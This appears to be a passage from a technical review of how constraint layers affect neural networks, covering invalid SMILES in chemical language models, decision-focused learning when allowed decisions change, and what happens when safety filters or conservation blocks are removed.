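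Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, trained 90 networks on SMILES and 90 on SELFIES. The SELFIES networks always produced valid molecules, while the SMILES networks did so 90.2 percent of the time on average. But after invalid strings were removed, the SMILES networks' molecules resembled the training molecules more closely than the SELFIES networks' molecules did. The main measure was the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which compares two sets of molecules using the activations of a network trained on chemistry. The more invalid strings the SMILES networks produced, the larger their advantage over the SELFIES networks, with a correlation of 0.77.

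The two notations differ in many ways, so Skinnider also relaxed the rules within SELFIES, decoding the same networks' strings first with carbon allowed five bonds and then with no bond limits. In each case a standard chemistry program discarded the invalid molecules. Allowing five bonds improved the match to the training molecules, and removing the limits improved it further, though SMILES generally still matched them better.

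This removal test is unusual because it takes the constraint away and then discards the invalid strings. Those strings were mostly poor guesses to which the networks gave low probability. The decoder turns them into valid but atypical molecules, with too few aromatic rings (flat, especially stable rings such as benzene) and too many rings of other kinds. For example, if 60 of 100 strings describe molecules with an aromatic ring, 30 describe molecules without one, and 10 are invalid, discarding the invalid strings leaves aromatic rings in 67 percent of the molecules. If the decoder instead turns all ten into molecules without an aromatic ring, the share is 60 percent.

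Skinnider then tested how well the networks generate molecules beyond their training data, using a database of all the roughly 975 million drug-like molecules with up to 13 non-hydrogen atoms. Each network trained on 100,000 of these molecules and generated 100 million strings, enough to cover at most about a tenth of the database. The SELFIES networks generated more valid molecules, but many of these were outside the database, and the SMILES networks generated a significantly larger share of the database. Because the whole notation differs between the two groups, and not only the validity rules, this comparison is weaker evidence about those rules than the test with the relaxed decoder.

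The harm comes from what the decoder does with these networks' mistakes after training, not from the training itself. The networks trained on strings converted from real molecules, which the decoder never had to repair, and no gradient passed through the decoder. A grammar mask has the same weakness when it forces a model to finish a bad beginning such as THEREFORE-DESC.

Whether discarding is better than repairing depends on how much a lost answer matters. It matters little when a network generates millions of molecules, since a single processor can check a million SMILES strings in 7.5 minutes. It matters more when each request gets one answer. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compares SMILES with DeepSMILES, a simplified notation that leaves fewer ways to make mistakes. DeepSMILES raised the share of valid predictions from 43.5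 to 54.2 percent. Among valid predictions, the average similarity to the correct fragment was about the same (0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES). If invalid predictions count as zero, DeepSMILES averages 0.36 and SMILES 0.29.

Later work on large language models supports both sides. In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues found that these models do worse when they write SELFIES than when they write SMILES. But they still use SELFIES to repair invalid output. The model writes SMILES, and only the invalid strings are converted into SELFIES. They report that this makes every molecule valid and leaves performance on other measures the same or better.

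### Using a predictor with a different problem

In decision-focused learning, a network predicts some unknown quantities, a solver uses them to choose the best allowed decision, and training rewards good decisions instead of accurate predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) reviews the field and compares eleven methods on seven problems. The solver acts as a constraint layer because every decision it returns is allowed. If the set of allowed decisions later changes, the network's predictions may no longer be useful.

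Suppose a network predicts a lorry's travel times and a solver picks the fastest open route. During training, routes A and B are open to lorries and C is closed to them, though cars still use C and record their travel times.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True time in minutes | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Network trained on decisions | 5 | 9 | 40 |
| Network trained on times | 22 | 27 | 26 |

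The solver chooses A with either network's predictions, so both networks produce the best decision. When A closes and C opens, the solver chooses C with the network trained on times, but B with the network trained on decisions, and B takes five minutes longer than C. The decision-trained network's prediction for C never affected a decision during training, so it got no training signal, just as the logit of a masked token gets none.

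In the notation of *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), the solver picks from a known allowed set S the decision w that minimises the total cost c·w, where c holds the predicted costs. All predictions that lead to the same decision in S are equally good for training, but they may lead to different decisions in another set. Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number never changes the decision, so training on decisions alone does not teach the network the right scale. A new requirement to arrive within 22 minutes would expose this, since the network predicts 9 minutes for route B. A network that learned swapped bits through XOR fails under AND for the same reason.

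Training on decisions is still useful when a network cannot predict all the times accurately, because it favors errors that do not affect the choice. If the network trained on times had predicted 26 minutes for A and 25 for B, its errors would have been moderate, but its decision would have been wrong.

Real methods may preserve more information about the size of the costs than the example suggests. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) explains that for many problems the best decision stays the same over a range of predictions and then jumps, so the gradient is often zero. Researchers therefore train on smoothed versions of the problem, and a smoothed loss can carry information about how large the costs are. How much of that information ends up in the predictions probably depends on the method.

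Few studies seem to have directly tested how a predictor trained through one allowed set works with another. The closest example is the shop recommender, where training with a masked loss seems to have preserved what the language model had already learned about titles outside the training catalogue. The lorry's network had learned nothing about route C beforehand, so there was nothing to preserve. Whether the predictions remain usable may therefore depend mostly on what the network had learned, before this training, about the options the old constraint excluded.

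Varying the allowed set during training should help. If different routes are closed on different days, the choice eventually comes down to each pair of routes, so the network has to learn their order, though still not their scale. The projection layer of Grontas and colleagues works with allowed sets that depend on the input. For a network trained on many such sets, another set of the same kind is just a new input. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) handles costs that drift over time, and proves guarantees for a network that keeps learning after each decision. Continued training is a practical way to handle change, but it doesn't show whether the old predictions would have worked without it.

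Changing the layer that enforces a requirement can make the output wrong even if the requirement stays the same, because the raw output may be correct only in combination with the original layer. In the earlier example, a projection onto pairs that sum to 1 turned a raw output of 5.7 and 5.3 into the correct 0.7 and 0.3. If we replace the projection with a layer that divides each number by their sum, the allowed set is the same, but the final output becomes 0.52 and 0.48.

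### Small errors after the constraint is gone

Removing a constraint also changes the inputs of any network that acts in steps. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues see an advantage in keeping a filtered agent from exploring unsafe states, because it can concentrate on the useful ones. But once the filter is off, a single mistake can take the agent to a state it has never seen, and it has had no practice at returning to safety by itself.

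Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action in 1 percent of steps. With the filter on, every such proposal is harmless. Without it, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Whether the robot recovers matters more than this figure. If it recovers immediately and continues as before, it takes 2 unsafe actions on average. If it never recovers, and every step from the first unsafe action onwards counts as a failure, it fails on an average of 114 of the 200 steps. A log of the filter's corrections would show the same 1 percent in both cases, because the filter prevents the situations in which they differ.

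The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere. A robot that makes all its unsafe proposals at one difficult corner will fail only on routes that pass that corner.

The clearest direct measurement of what happens when a constraint is removed comes from *CAMulator*, which predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the next input. When Chapman and colleagues switched off the conservation blocks, the simulation immediately violated the conservation laws, losing air, water and energy. After about 60 steps, roughly halfway through the first month, it settled into a steady but wrong climate and could still run indefinitely.

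The way the blocks work may explain the immediate departure. One block multiplies all the predicted rainfall by a single factor to balance the global water budget before the loss is computed. If the raw rainfall doubled everywhere, the factor would halve and the loss would stay the same, so training through the block gives the network no signal about total rainfall. The network did get that signal earlier, during 113 passes through the data without the blocks, before 77 passes with them. Chapman and colleagues do not report how well it conserved water at the end of the first stage. Without that control, we cannot tell whether training with the blocks made the drift worse.

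Networks trained on their own violations can drift too. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) trains a network to predict step by step how a mixture separates into its two components, whose overall proportions must not change. The network had a penalty in training and no projection at any stage, and it could not guarantee that the proportions would stay constant over long runs. An error of 0.01 percent per step grows to about 10 percent after 1,000 steps if it always has the same sign.

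The filter-removal experiments with robots report results for whole flights or journeys, so they don't separate an agent's first mistake from its consequences. The drone experiment still suggests that an agent can do well with little experience outside the limits if it rarely proposes leaving them. None of the filtered agents had much of that experience, but those trained with a large enough correction penalty flew well on average without the filter. Starting an unfiltered agent just outside the limits and recording how often it gets back would test recovery directly.
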